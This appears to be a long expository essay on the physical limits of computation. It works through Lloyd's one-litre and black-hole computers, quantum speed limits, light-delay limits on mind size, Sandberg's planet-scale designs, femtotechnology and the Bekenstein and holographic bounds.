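The arrows cancel fastest when half the blend is at zero energy and half is at 2E. Once the second arrow has made a half-turn, the two point in opposite directions. Levitin and Toffoli (2009) proved in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* that such a state reaches the limit exactly, so nobody can tighten the formula.

One joule therefore allows about 6 × 10^33 flips a second between two states. Margolus and Levitin found that the maximum rate is half that for a long sequence in which every state is new.

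Reilly and Lloyd point out that quantum logic gates already reach this limit, if E counts only the energy of the interaction that drives the gate. *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit* (2025) supports this for superconducting machines. Its method infers the energy from the shortest gate time, and the result agrees with the typical energies that drive such qubits. These machines are slow because the driving energy is so small. A proton in a magnetic field of ten tesla has an interaction energy of about 1.4 × 10^-25 joules, enough to flip its spin in roughly a nanosecond. The proton's mass contains 10^15 times as much energy, but that energy contributes nothing to the computation.

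### The one-litre computer

Lloyd's thought experiment uses all the energy in a kilogram of mass for computation. That energy is 9.0 × 10^16 joules, the same as a 21-megaton bomb releases. Dividing it by h/4 gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, about 8 × 10^29 times the rate of the Rubin data centre in the previous section.

The machine's maximum memory in bits is its maximum entropy divided by k ln 2. To estimate that entropy, Lloyd assumes the whole kilogram turns into light inside the box. Light with this much energy in a litre has a temperature of 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin and enough entropy for 2.1 × 10^31 bits. Including other kinds of particle would change the answer little, since 10,000 times as many kinds would only multiply it by ten.

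Lloyd argues that a box of hot light could store information, even though it seems too disordered to do so, because the thermal calculation only counts the available states. The working computer would be in one exact state at each moment, and would look like a thermal glow only to someone who did not know which state it was in.

In one Planck time, the machine performs 5.4 × 10^50 × 5.4 × 10^-44 operations, or about 29 million. It has 2 × 10^31 bits, so only about one bit in 7 × 10^23 flips in that time. Each bit flips about 10^19 times a second, or once every 10^24 Planck times or so. The total is huge because the machine has so many parts, none of which works anywhere near Planck speed. A signal takes even longer to cross the box, some 3 × 10^-10 seconds, which is enough time for each bit to flip billions of times.

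### Putting the energy into fewer bits

Lloyd's total stays the same however the energy is divided, so a designer could concentrate it in fewer bits. Taken literally, the formula implies that a single bit with the whole kilogram's energy could flip in 2 × 10^-51 seconds, 29 million times shorter than the Planck time.

Gorelik made the same complaint about Bremermann's limit, and attributed the absurdity to its ignoring the processor's size. He corrected it by extending to processors the argument that no clock can measure less than about a Planck time. A processor of mass M has to be longer than about GM/c² to avoid collapsing into a black hole, and a signal needs time to cross that length. Gorelik concludes that no processor can exceed about 10^43 serial steps a second, and the fastest would have roughly the Planck mass. For one kilogram, his size condition gives a minimum of 2.5 × 10^-36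 seconds per step, or 46 million Planck times.

Ng (2008), in *Spacetime foam*, adds memory to this argument. Suppose a computer has I bits and each flips ν times a second. Its energy limits Iν to about mc²/ħ, while its size limits ν to about c³/Gm. Multiplying the two limits cancels the mass and leaves

Iν² ≲ c⁵/ħG

The right-hand side is one divided by the square of the Planck time, so a computer whose bits all flipped once per Planck time could have only about one bit. With 10^16 bits, about a petabyte, each flip would take at least 10^8 Planck times. The same kilogram squeezed into a black hole would roughly reach that limit. Both arguments are rough and combine quantum theory and gravity where the combination is least trustworthy. Still, they are a strong reason to doubt that anything with enough memory to be a mind could take Planck-time steps.

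### Errors, heat and pressure

Lloyd acknowledged that his computer would be hard to run. Some operations will go wrong, and the machine must get rid of the resulting disorder, which it can radiate from its surface. A one-litre cube at the laptop's temperature can radiate about 7 × 10^40 bits a second. At 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, the machine can therefore make only about one error per ten billion operations without overheating.

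Even at that error rate, the computer would give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun. It would need the same power as input, so a one-kilogram machine would have to receive the energy equivalent of 4.5 million tonnes of mass every second. Lloyd took this as a clear sign that a real computer should run well below the maximum speed.

The box would also have to withstand the pressure of light at this density, about 3 × 10^19 pascals, or around a thousand times the pressure at the centre of the Sun. Lloyd compared the memory to a thermonuclear explosion and remarked that "packaging issues alone" made the limit unlikely to be reached. Designers of quantum computers choose low energies and temperatures because they need fine control over every part.

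Lloyd's estimate also assumes that a kilogram of matter can turn entirely into light. Fusing hydrogen releases less than 1% of its mass as energy, because the protons and neutrons survive. No experiment has detected a change in their total number, after subtracting antiparticles. Lloyd set this rule aside because a black hole might form and evaporate inside the computer, which would violate the rule. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how to build such a computer.

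### One bit per atom

In Lloyd's less extreme case, the kilogram remains ordinary matter. It has about 10^25 atoms, and each could store a bit in its nucleus, as atoms in small quantum computers already did in 2000. The natural forces between nuclei and electrons would allow about 10^15 operations per second on each bit, or about 10^40 operations per second in total.

This machine needs no exotic energy source. By the Margolus–Levitin bound, 10^15 flips a second take at least 1.7 × 10^-19 joules per atom, an energy typical of chemistry. The whole kilogram needs 1.7 million joules, less than half the energy in a kilogram of TNT.

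Errors are a more serious obstacle. If one operation in ten billion went wrong, clearing the errors at room temperature would release at least three billion watts of heat. To keep the heat to a kilowatt, the machine could make at most one error in about 3 × 10^16 operations, and almost all its logic would have to be reversible. Getting data in and out would also be slow. Lloyd calculated that reading and rewriting 10^23 bits, a hundredth of this memory, would take thousands of years over a link carrying 10^12 bits a second.

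| Machine | Operations per second | Time per step | In Planck times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin data centre | 7 × 10^20 | 5 × 10^-10 s | 10^34 |
| One bit per atom | 10^40 | 10^-15 s | 2 × 10^28 |
| Lloyd's one-litre computer | 5.4 × 10^50 | 10^-19 s | 2 × 10^24 |

The data centre's step is one H100 clock cycle. From the first row to the last, throughput rises by 30 orders of magnitude, while step time falls by fewer than ten.

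### Computing without distinguishable steps

All these figures assume that each logical operation takes the machine to a state fully distinguishable from the previous one. Ordinary computers work this way, but two physicists independently showed in 2017 that a quantum computer does not have to.

*Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (Sinitsyn, 2017) gives the simpler example. A machine receives a long string of 0s and 1s and must keep track of the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by 2n. An ordinary counter flips at least one bit for every 1, and each flip takes at least h/4E. Sinitsyn instead turns a single quantum spin by a small angle for every 1, and n turns reverse its direction. At the same energy, each turn takes 1/n as long as a full flip.

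No measurement can read the count from the spin, because neighbouring directions are too alike. But remainders of 0 and n leave the spin pointing in exactly opposite directions, so one measurement at the end can rule out one of them. That is enough for Sinitsyn's task, which is to name one of 0 and n that is not the remainder. The task is contrived, and small errors in the angle build up. He estimated that, with qubits that were good for 2017, the method would give a wrong answer a tenth of the time in the worst case for strings of about 10,000 characters.

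*Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a method that works for any program. It builds on a design by the physicist Richard Feynman, in which one group of qubits holds the data and another group, the clock register, tracks progress through the program. The clock register is a row of qubits containing a single 1, whose position records how many gates have acted on the data. Fixed interactions between the qubits let the 1 move along the row. Each move forward applies the next gate, and each move back undoes the last one applied.

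Like a quantum particle, the 1 can be spread over many positions at once. Jordan prepares it as a wavepacket, a travelling wave about as wide as the program is long. For a program of G gates, he adds G blank positions before the program and G after it, where nothing happens to the data. The packet starts over the first blank stretch, moves across the program and finishes over the last blank stretch. Wherever a measurement then finds the 1, all G gates have acted and the data qubits hold the answer.

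The packet's state becomes fully distinguishable from its earlier state only after the packet has moved its own width. The machine therefore passes through about three distinguishable states, whether G is a thousand or 10^50. The Margolus–Levitin bound holds, but it limits only the changes between those three states, and all G gates happen during the same journey.

The clock register keeps the gates in order despite this blurred timing, so in every part of the wave where gate 7 has acted, gates 1 to 6 have acted too. The packet widens as it travels, so Jordan allows extra blank positions. In his worked example, with 2G blank positions at each end, the machine finishes the program with a probability of at least 88%.

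The loophole extends beyond these two designs. *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* (2026) points out that an adiabatic quantum search, which slowly transforms a starting state into the solution, also reaches a nearly distinguishable state only once. Conversely, *Quantum Frequential Computing* (2024) notes that a useful computer needs far more structure than a system that merely runs through distinguishable states, although it also gives a design that could in theory reach the quantum rate.

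Jordan's machine is energy-efficient rather than fast. If the interactions between qubits have a fixed strength, the gate rate in his basic version falls as 1/G while the energy falls as 1/G². Longer programs therefore run more slowly but get more speed per joule. Raising the speed at a fixed energy requires interactions that get stronger as the program gets longer. Jordan leaves open whether any design could avoid this and whether such a machine could correct its errors. *Constraints on physical computers in holographic spacetimes* (2023) calls the interactions the machine needs "likely unphysical".

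The clock register would also be a problem at Lloyd's scale. The basic design uses one clock qubit per gate, so a program of 10^50 gates would need 10^50 clock qubits in a box that holds about 10^31 qubits. Jordan describes a compressed clock that would need only about 10^25 clock qubits, but it requires six qubits to interact at once, and he does not know how to keep those qubits close together.

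### What restores a limit

Jordan does not think unlimited speed is possible, but he shows that energy alone does not rule it out. He suggests two further assumptions that would: a maximum density of qubits and a maximum speed for signals. If neighbouring qubits are a distance d apart, a gate between them takes at least d/c. The same limit applies to the wavepacket, because it travels along a row of real qubits and cannot move faster than light.

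These assumptions give almost the same answer for Lloyd's computer as before. With 2.1 × 10^31 bits in a litre, neighbouring bits are about 3.6 × 10^-12 metres apart, and light crosses that gap in 1.2 × 10^-20 seconds. If the bits all work in pairs at that pace, they perform 9 × 10^50 operations a second, less than twice Lloyd's figure. The two figures are close because light stores the bits, and its wavelength determines both how tightly they fit and how quickly they change.

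Lloyd's number therefore still holds as an estimate for a litre of hot light, but it no longer follows from energy alone. Energy matters because it limits how many bits fit in the box. A different limit on the density of bits would give a different maximum speed. The highest limit Jordan mentions is about 10^69 bits per square metre of a region's surface. A litre at that limit would allow a gate about every 10^-32 seconds, still more than 10^11 Planck times, but it would be a black hole several times as massive as the Earth. Jordan doubts that his argument holds there, since quantum gravity may make it unclear what it means for two qubits to be neighbours.

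A computer placed where time runs faster than it does for its user would appear to speed up, but Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that energy limits this relativistic speedup too. If the computer and its user can withstand energies up to E, relativistic effects can multiply the speed by at most about 2.7 in each interval of ħ/E. This limit is loose, because for a machine that withstands one electronvolt, a typical energy in chemistry, the interval is only 7 × 10^-16 seconds.

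The surest way to shorten a step in a stationary machine is to pack the bits more closely. Neighbouring atoms in a solid are about 2 × 10^-10 metres apart, and light takes nearly 10^-18 seconds to cross that distance, so a gate between two of them must last at least 10^25 Planck times.

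## Nuclear matter and planet-sized machines: how size limits the speed of thought

Packing bits closely speeds up steps that involve only neighbouring parts. But a thought that needs information from the whole machine takes at least as long as light takes to cross the machine, however fast the parts switch, because no signal travels faster than light.

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures this delay with a ratio:

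S = length / (signal speed × time per step)

S is the number of steps each part takes while a signal crosses the machine. A human brain is about 0.1 metres long and its fast nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal crosses it in about a millisecond. Its neurons also take about a millisecond per cycle, so S is about 1.

### A brain-sized machine

A signal travelling at the speed of light would cross a brain-sized machine in 3.3 × 10^-10 seconds, three million times faster than the millisecond a nerve signal takes to cross a brain. If the machine's parts have to exchange signals as often per thought as a brain's do, it can think at most three million times faster than a brain, however fast its switches are. Many nerve fibres carry signals at less than 100 metres a second, so thoughts that depend mainly on those fibres could speed up more.

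An argument based on heat gives a similar number. A comment on *True Sources of Disagreement* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that neurons release about a million times Landauer's minimum heat per synaptic operation. A machine working at that minimum could therefore run a brain's operations a million times faster on the same power, without reversible logic.

*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* considers even faster minds. At a million times human speed, a mind would live through a year every 30 seconds. At a billion times, the post concludes, a unified mind would have to fit inside a desktop computer's case. The post gives the distance light travels per subjective second at that speed as 300 centimetres, but the correct figure is 30. A signal would therefore take a third of a subjective second to cross ten centimetres, compared with a thousandth of a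 second in a brain. Such a mind may be possible, but its parts would exchange signals hundreds of times less often per thought than a brain's do. To match the brain's delay of a thousandth of a second in subjective time, the machine could be only 0.3 millimetres wide.

Shrinking a machine reduces its memory. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, points out that light travels 300 nanometres in a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds). A femtosecond is the step time of Lloyd's computer with one bit per atom. If a machine with femtosecond steps is larger than this, some of its parts cannot affect each other within a step. A diamond cube 300 nanometres wide has about five billion atoms. At one bit per atom it could store some 600 megabytes, about 1/500 of the main memory of one Rubin chip.

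### From the Planck length to a shell around the Sun

| Machine | Width | Light crosses it in | Compared with a nerve signal crossing a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Planck length | 1.6 × 10^-35 m | 5.4 × 10^-44 s | 2 × 10^40 times faster |
| Proton-sized | 1.7 × 10^-15 m | 5.6 × 10^-24 s | 2 × 10^20 times faster |
| Brain-sized | 0.1 m | 3.3 × 10^-10 s | 3 million times faster |
| Earth-sized | 1.3 × 10^7 m | 0.04 s | 40 times slower |
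| Shell at Earth's distance from the Sun | 3 × 10^11 m | 1,000 s | 1 million times slower |

A machine that took one global step per Planck time could be no wider than a Planck length, and by Ng's estimate in the previous section it could hold about one bit. Even if the parts of a larger machine could step that fast, a signal would need many steps to cross it. Crossing a machine as wide as a proton would take 10^20 steps.

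Size already slows some animals. According to Fox (2011), in *The Limits of Intelligence*, signals take over 100 times longer to cross an elephant's brain than to cross a brain one five-millionth its size, and the delay between brain and foot forces the elephant to rely less on reflexes and plan each step.

A planet-sized mind could think at human speed. Sandberg notes that the human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, so a mind running at that speed could be spread over about 30,000 kilometres before signal delays slowed it down. A shell around the Sun would be too large to think that fast. A reader of Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) calculated that sending a job to the far side of the Sun and getting the result back would take about 35 minutes, no matter how many processors worked on it.

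### Sandberg's three giant computers

Sandberg's 1999 paper sketches three enormous machines.

| Design | Width | Density | Maximum memory | Typical internal delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus, a solid planet-sized computer | 18,000 km | 3,300 kg/m³ | 10^47 bits | 0.04 s |
| Uranos, a swarm around a star | 3 × 10^8 km | ordinary matter, widely scattered | 10^52 bits | 660 s |
| Chronos, a ball of quark matter | 200 km | 10^20 kg/m³ | 5 × 10^61 bits | 0.0003 s |

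Zeus, which Sandberg calls a "Jupiter brain", is a ball of diamond-like carbon with 1.8 times the Earth's mass. Its processing nodes are 0.3 millimetres wide and switch once per picosecond (10^-12 seconds), so a signal can cross a node in one step. Each node has about 100 links. Only one of these runs to a distant part of the machine, but the long links take up 2,200 times as much space as the nodes. The nodes form a surface layer 1,350 metres thick, and nearly everything beneath it is wiring.

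Sandberg gives Zeus 5 × 10^37 nodes, which can't be right, because that many nodes of the size he specifies would fill hundreds of thousands of balls as big as Zeus. His dimensions allow about 5 × 10^28 nodes. If each performs one operation per step, Zeus performs 5 × 10^40 operations a second, although Sandberg expects each node to contain many processors. At its working temperature of 4 kelvin, Zeus can radiate only 10^10 watts, as much power as a hundred large data centres use. That is enough to erase 2.6 × 10^32 bits a second, or at most one bit for every 200 million operations, so almost all of its logic must be reversible.

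Uranos runs on sunlight and can erase about 3 × 10^13 times as many bits per second as Zeus, but a message between two of its parts takes 11 minutes on average. Sandberg suggests keeping machines like Zeus in orbit outside it as archives.

Chronos is the design that uses matter at nuclear density and above. Its makers would collapse half the mass of a globular star cluster, 5 × 10^35 kilograms, into a ball of quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons. It would shine about as brightly as a quasar, and powering it would use up the rest of the cluster in about a million years.

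Chronos could not exist, because its radius is 100 kilometres and its mass would form a black hole within any radius smaller than about 740,000 kilometres. Sandberg relies on rotation to prevent the collapse, but even if all the matter circled at the speed of light, a ball this small would have thousands of times too little spin to prevent it. Chronos would also be more than 400 times as dense as an atomic nucleus.

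A neutron star is about 24 kilometres wide, and light crosses it in 8 × 10^-5 seconds, only 12 times faster than a nerve signal crosses a brain. Nuclear reactions take around 4 × 10^-24 seconds, so a component working at that speed would complete 2 × 10^19 steps while a signal crossed the star.

### Logic gates made of quarks

Computing with nuclei or their parts is usually called femtotechnology, after the femtometre (10^-15 metres), roughly the size of a proton. In *Femtotech*, Yudkowsky (2000) asked a mailing list whether anyone had "run any numbers" on it. Sandberg replied that he had seen no convincing model of anything as versatile as nanotechnology, which builds with atoms and molecules. He wrote that heat makes the parts of a nanomachine shake, whereas quantum uncertainty would blur the parts of a nuclear machine, which strong forces would have to hold in place.

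De Garis (2011) later proposed specific logic gates in *Femtotech*. He skipped the picometre scale, between atoms and nuclei, because nothing in nature at that scale can be used as a building material. A futurist book reviewed at Fourmilab nevertheless extrapolates a trend to predict that picometre engineering will arrive in 2072, in a note that "entirely lost" the reviewer.

De Garis's gates use a property of quarks called colour, which is unrelated to visible colour. A quark can be red, green or blue. The gluons that bind quarks together each carry a colour and an anticolour, and a quark can absorb a gluon only if the colours balance. A blue quark that absorbs a red–antiblue gluon becomes red, because the blue and antiblue cancel. De Garis uses red for 1 and blue for 0.

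His NOT gate is a small region containing both red–antiblue and blue–antired gluons. A blue quark that enters can absorb only a red–antiblue gluon and leaves red, while a red quark can absorb only a blue–antired gluon and leaves blue. The OR gate has two regions. A red quark entering region A emits a red–antiblue gluon, which travels to region B and turns a blue quark there red. The quark leaving B is therefore red if either input was red. In the AND gate, blue inputs emit gluons that turn red quarks blue. These three gates are enough to build any logic circuit.

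De Garis himself raises the main objection, which is that no experiment has isolated a quark. Pulling one out of a proton takes so much energy that a new quark and antiquark appear, and the result is another composite particle instead of a free quark. He concedes that his assumption of isolated quarks "seems unphysical and unrealistic".

Nothing prevents a quark that has just turned blue in the NOT gate from absorbing the other kind of gluon and turning red again. The answer would also be impossible to read, because in the standard theory of the strong force only colour-neutral combinations are observable, and which colour counts as red is an arbitrary choice that can differ from place to place. De Garis suggests using larger groups of quarks, balls of gluons or chains that might form in a cooling quark–gluon plasma, but he doesn't describe gates for any of them.

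Part of his claimed 10^24-fold improvement comes from greater density, which mainly saves space. A kilogram of nuclear matter has about 6 × 10^26 protons and neutrons, while a kilogram of ordinary matter has about 10^25 atoms, so at one bit per particle the nuclear matter stores only 60 times as much. But compressed to nuclear density, a brain's 1.4 kilograms would form a ball about two micrometres wide, which light crosses in 8 × 10^-15 seconds. That is about 130 billion times faster than a nerve signal crosses a brain, but it is still 10^29 Planck times.

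Memory is also a problem for de Garis's idea of civilisations inside particles. Sandberg calculates from the Bekenstein bound, the most information a region of given size and energy can hold, that a proton can store at most 44 bits, about enough for five letters of ordinary text.

### Holding nuclear matter together

Atomic nuclei hold together without outside pressure, but the heaviest stable one, lead-208, has only 208 protons and neutrons. In heavier nuclei, the electric repulsion between protons makes them decay. Nuclei in a solid are an atom's width apart, so storing bits in them would not shorten the light delay between neighbours.

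Neutron stars can be far larger because gravity compresses them. Sandberg's formula for the pressure at the centre of a uniform ball is

P = 3GM²/8πR⁴

For a star with 1.4 times the Sun's mass and a radius of 12 kilometres, this gives a pressure of about 3 × 10^33 pascals. Sandberg estimates that diamond fails at 1.6 × 10^11 pascals, so no container made of atoms could come close to holding a piece of the star's core. Without that pressure the neutrons would fly apart, and free neutrons decay in about 15 minutes.

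Some proposals involve dense matter that would hold itself together. The engineer Alexander Bolonkin, quoted by Futurismic, proposes thin threads of degenerate matter, the kind found in collapsed stars, at normal temperature and pressure. He acknowledges that no such threads are known in nature. In *There’s Plenty More Room at the Bottom* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel discusses Bolonkin's idea along with strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the usual up and down quarks. Goertzel acknowledges that nobody knows whether large strangelets can be stable, and that the calculations were too hard for the tools of the time.

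Goertzel suggests that an AI slightly better than humans at physics might solve the problem, then use femtotechnology to run a far more capable AI. Better calculations could well show whether such matter is stable, but they could not make it stable if it isn't. Goertzel also strongly suspects that rapid progress to superhuman AI would not need femtotechnology.

Stable matter would also need an internal structure that can store information. Sandberg describes models in which quark and nuclear matter form droplets, rods and sheets deep inside neutron stars, but he says quark matter may be "just a homogeneous glop". Most of a neutron star is probably a superfluid, a liquid that flows without friction and would store information poorly.

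Heat is a further obstacle, even though Sandberg expects nuclear bonds to survive temperatures of about 10^9 kelvin. If every proton and neutron in the two-micrometre ball performed one operation per nuclear reaction time, the ball would perform 2 × 10^50 operations a second. At 10^9 kelvin, its surface could radiate about 9 × 10^17 watts, five times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even that would remove only enough heat to allow one bit to be erased for every 2 × 10^18 operations. The machine would have to run almost without errors, and its power supply would have to replace the energy of its entire mass several times a second.

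Particle colliders reach nuclear speeds, but only very briefly. Lloyd treats a collision between two heavy nuclei at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York as a computation. The nuclei have enough energy for an operation every 10^-29 seconds and enough states for at least 10^4 bits. The collision lasts about 10^-25 seconds, which leaves time for 10^4 operations, or roughly one per bit. An experimenter could in principle program it by preparing the nuclei's motion and internal states. But one operation per bit leaves no time for a long chain of steps, and the nuclei then fly apart. Such collisions also produce the quark–gluon plasma that de Garis hopes to use, which lasts only a few times 10^-23 seconds.

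### Does a large mind have to be unified?

Sandberg answers the light-delay argument by saying that a mind can run at several speeds at once. People react quickly because low-level systems in the brain handle most perception and movement on their own, and slower high-level systems step in when needed. Conscious experience seems unified despite delays of hundreds of milliseconds. A much larger mind could have more levels, with the slowest at the top, and might not notice how slow its top level was.

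As with any parallel machine, this works only to the extent that the task can be divided. In his 2018 paper, Sandberg contrasts adding numbers, which divides well, with predicting the paths of three bodies that attract each other, which does not. A billion processors can add a billion numbers in about 30 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. Predicting the three paths has no comparable shortcut, because each moment depends on the last.

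The reply defends large machines well, but it doesn't support the claim about Planck-time thinking. The fastest parts have to be small, and a part small enough to act as a unit within one Planck time is too small to hold a thought.

Signal delays could also make a large machine a group of separate minds rather than a single one. Each of Zeus's nodes contains about 5 × 10^18 atoms. At ten atoms per bit, a node could store some 60 petabytes, which might well be enough for a mind. If that mind ran a billion times faster than a person, a message from a distant node would take more than a year of its own time to arrive. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* predicts that minds in this position would drift apart, as human languages and cultures did when news travelled slowly, and that a single authority could hardly govern them. A commenter on the post replies that a fast mind can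 slow itself down whenever it needs to wait. That would help it keep in step with the others, but it would have to give up its speed to do so.

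## Black holes as computers

A black hole is a region whose gravity is so strong that nothing inside it can escape, not even light. Its boundary is the horizon. In *Black Hole Computers*, Lloyd and Ng (2004) treat a black hole as a computer squeezed to its smallest possible size. They call it the "supreme serial computer" because a signal crosses it in about the time one of its bits takes to flip.

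At the other extreme, each bit in Lloyd's one-litre computer flips about 10^10 times while light crosses the box. If the same kilogram is squeezed into a smaller box, fewer bits share its energy, so each one flips faster, but the crossing time shrinks even more. By Lloyd's formulas for hot light, a box a ten-thousandth as wide has a flip time 1,000 times shorter and a crossing time 10,000 times shorter, so each bit flips only a tenth as many times per crossing. The machine becomes more serial as it shrinks, until its own gravity turns it into a black hole.

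### How much information fits in a region

The limit on memory comes from a puzzle about entropy. The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy never decreases, yet when a box of hot gas falls into a black hole, the entropy outside the hole goes down. In 1972 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed that a black hole has entropy proportional to the area of its horizon. Stephen Hawking's calculations two years later showed that this entropy, in units of Boltzmann's constant k, is a quarter of the horizon's area in squared Planck lengths.

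If the second law holds, the hole must gain at least as much entropy as the box had. The review *The holographic principle* shows how this limits what the box can contain. Suppose a box of radius R and energy E hangs on a rope above a hole of much larger radius b. Lowering it slowly extracts work, much as a falling weight drives a clock, so the box has less energy left to give the hole. When the box almost touches the horizon, its centre is still a distance R away, and the remaining energy is ER/2b. Each joule added to a hole of radius b raises its entropy by 4πkb/ħc, so the hole gains 2πkER/ħc. The size of the hole has cancelled out. The box can't have had more entropy than this, which in bits means

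information ≤ 2πER/(ħc ln 2)

The Bekenstein bound is the maximum amount of information that a system of a given energy and size can store. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, it is 1.6 × 10^42 bits, about 75 billion times as many as Lloyd's hot light holds. The number of times each bit flips while light crosses the computer differs from this ratio only by a factor of about seven. A black hole stores exactly the maximum, so compression can't make a computer more serial than a black hole.

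A second thought experiment, by Leonard Susskind, gives a limit on entropy that does not depend on energy. An object inside a sphere of area A must have less mass than a black hole filling the sphere, or it would already be one. If a shell of matter with exactly the missing mass falls in, the result is a black hole of area A, so the original object can't have had more entropy than that hole. This is the holographic bound, about 1.4 × 10^69 bits per square metre of surface. Bekenstein's *Holographic bound from second law of thermodynamics* supports Susskind's argument with further thought experiments.

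Under the holographic bound, the maximum memory capacity of a region grows with its surface area, not its volume. Doubling the width of a box therefore raises its maximum capacity only fourfold, even though the box has room for eight times as many memory cells. *Jerusalem Lectures on Black Holes and Quantum Information* (2014) explains that trying to use more of the region's possible states makes a black hole.

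Physicists have long disputed Bekenstein's argument about the box. William Unruh and Robert Wald pointed out that radiation pushes up on a box held just above a horizon. Lowering the box therefore yields less work, and the second law holds without Bekenstein's bound. Bekenstein replied that this buoyancy is negligible for thick boxes. In *Comment on entropy bounds and the generalized second law*, Pelath and Wald rejected his assumptions about hot matter.

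Horacio Casini derived a version of the Bekenstein bound from quantum field theory. *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (Hayden and Wang, 2023) describes this version as widely accepted and proven, but calls the idea that it limits all information "folklore". Hayden and Wang found that zero-bits, an unusual resource for quantum communication, can exceed the bound when only the receiver is confined to a region. The bound holds again if both sender and receiver are suitably confined. A computer that writes and reads its own memory seems closer to the second case, so I would still use the bound to estimate how much such a machine can store.

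### Input, scrambling and output

To use Lloyd and Ng's computer, a programmer would encode the data and instructions in the matter that forms the black hole, or in matter that falls in later. The hole's internal dynamics would then process the information. Because every bit can interact with every other in about the time it takes to flip one bit, these dynamics quickly scramble the input, spreading each piece across the whole hole.

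The output would leave the black hole as Hawking radiation. Quantum effects near the horizon create pairs of particles, one of which falls in while the other escapes with some of the hole's energy, so the hole slowly shrinks and eventually disappears. A black hole's temperature is inversely proportional to its mass, so small holes are hotter and evaporate faster.

Hawking originally concluded that this radiation was random. If so, a black hole would destroy its input and could never return an answer. But quantum mechanics preserves information, and by 2004 most physicists, including Hawking, thought that the radiation carried it out in scrambled form. They had not settled how it got out. Lloyd and Ng discuss a proposal in which the particles falling in transfer the information to their escaping partners, but the proposal requires an assumption outside ordinary quantum mechanics.

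Even if the information does escape, the radiation looks completely random for roughly the first half of the hole's life, Reilly and Lloyd explain. The answer can be recovered, in principle, only after that point, and only by measuring all the radiation together.

### A hole of one kilogram

A kilogram of matter becomes a black hole when compressed to a radius of 2GM/c², or 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, about a trillionth of the radius of a proton. The holographic bound limits its information to 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or 4.8 petabytes. That is less than half the main memory of the 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100-megawatt data centre.

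The hole's energy allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, the same as for the one-litre computer. Dividing the number of bits by this rate gives 7 × 10^-35 seconds per flip, as measured by a distant observer. A signal takes about 1.6 × 10^-35 seconds to travel halfway around the horizon. Each flip is more than 500 trillion times faster than in the one-litre computer, but still takes 1.3 billion Planck times.

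The hole would not last long. Reilly and Lloyd give a simple formula for its lifetime:

t = 5120πG²M³/ħc⁴

For one kilogram, this is 8 × 10^-17 seconds. Lloyd's 2000 paper gives about 10^-19 seconds because it counts more kinds of particle than the simple formula, which in effect includes only one. A one-kilogram hole, at about 10^23 kelvin, is hot enough to emit every known kind, and each drains energy from it. With about 100 kinds, counting polarisations separately, the lifetime falls to around 8 × 10^-19 seconds. A more detailed formula in *New cosmological constraints on primordial black holes* (2009) gives 4 × 10^-19 seconds. Undiscovered particles would shorten it further. Lloyd and Ng's article gives 10^-21 seconds without showing the calculation.

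Using his own figure, Lloyd estimates that the hole could perform about 10^32 operations before it disappeared. The Rubin data centre would need more than 4,000 years to do as many. But each bit would flip only about 1.4 × 10^15 times in sequence, and an H100 chip goes through that many clock cycles in nine days.

### Towards the Planck mass

A smaller hole is faster, because the flip time is proportional to its mass. But its memory is proportional to the square of its mass, so a hole with half the flip time has a quarter of the memory. A half-gram hole would have 1.2 gigabytes of memory and flip each bit in about 650,000 Planck times. It would last long enough to flip each bit some 1.4 billion times.

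According to the formulas, a black hole of one Planck mass, about 22 micrograms, would hold 18 bits, about enough for two letters of text, and each bit would take 28 Planck times to flip. The formula that counts all known kinds of particle gives the hole a lifetime of around 80 Planck times, so each bit would flip fewer than three times.

The calculation is least reliable for a Planck-mass black hole, the only case that approaches Planck-time steps, and these numbers shouldn't be trusted. The formulas assume that the hole shrinks smoothly, but a typical particle leaving it would carry away about a tenth of the hole's mass. Dvali and Osmanov (2023) also argue, in *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations*, that the known particle species make quantum gravity strong at about ten Planck lengths. A Planck-mass hole has a radius of two Planck lengths,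 well below the size at which they think Einstein's theory still applies.

### Making the hole

Making a one-kilogram black hole would require compressing matter or light to about 10^80 kilograms per cubic metre. Lloyd writes that no known technology could do this. *No black holes from light* (Álvarez-Domínguez, Garay and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when light is focused on a small sphere from all sides. Long before a hole forms, the electric field becomes strong enough to create electrons and positrons, which escape and carry energy away. They conclude that this energy loss prevents light from forming any hole with a radius between 10^-29 and 10^8 metres, a range that includes the one-kilogram hole. By their formula, overcoming the loss at that size would take about 10^57 watts, or 10^16 times the output of the brightest quasars.

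Page (2025), in *Light Black Holes from Light*, replies that their argument depends on light arriving from many directions. Light waves travelling in the same direction do not create pairs, so two suitably shaped pulses could collide head-on and form a hole before much energy escaped, even at sizes close to the Planck length. This seems to refute the claim that such holes are impossible in principle. Page still agrees that people are highly unlikely to make one by any foreseeable means. His pulses are also smooth, uniform waves, whereas a programmer would need to imprint petabytes of input on them.

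### Errors and decoding

Reilly and Lloyd found a further problem in how a hole's operations and memory grow with its mass. The number of operations per second is proportional to M and the lifetime to M³, so the total number of operations is proportional to M⁴. The memory is proportional only to M². If a fixed fraction of operations go wrong, a large enough hole produces more disorder than it can store. To avoid this, the error rate must be below roughly

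(Planck mass / M)²

For a one-kilogram black hole, that is about one error in 2 × 10^15 operations. Reilly and Lloyd conclude that error correction appears "physically intractable" even for very small holes.

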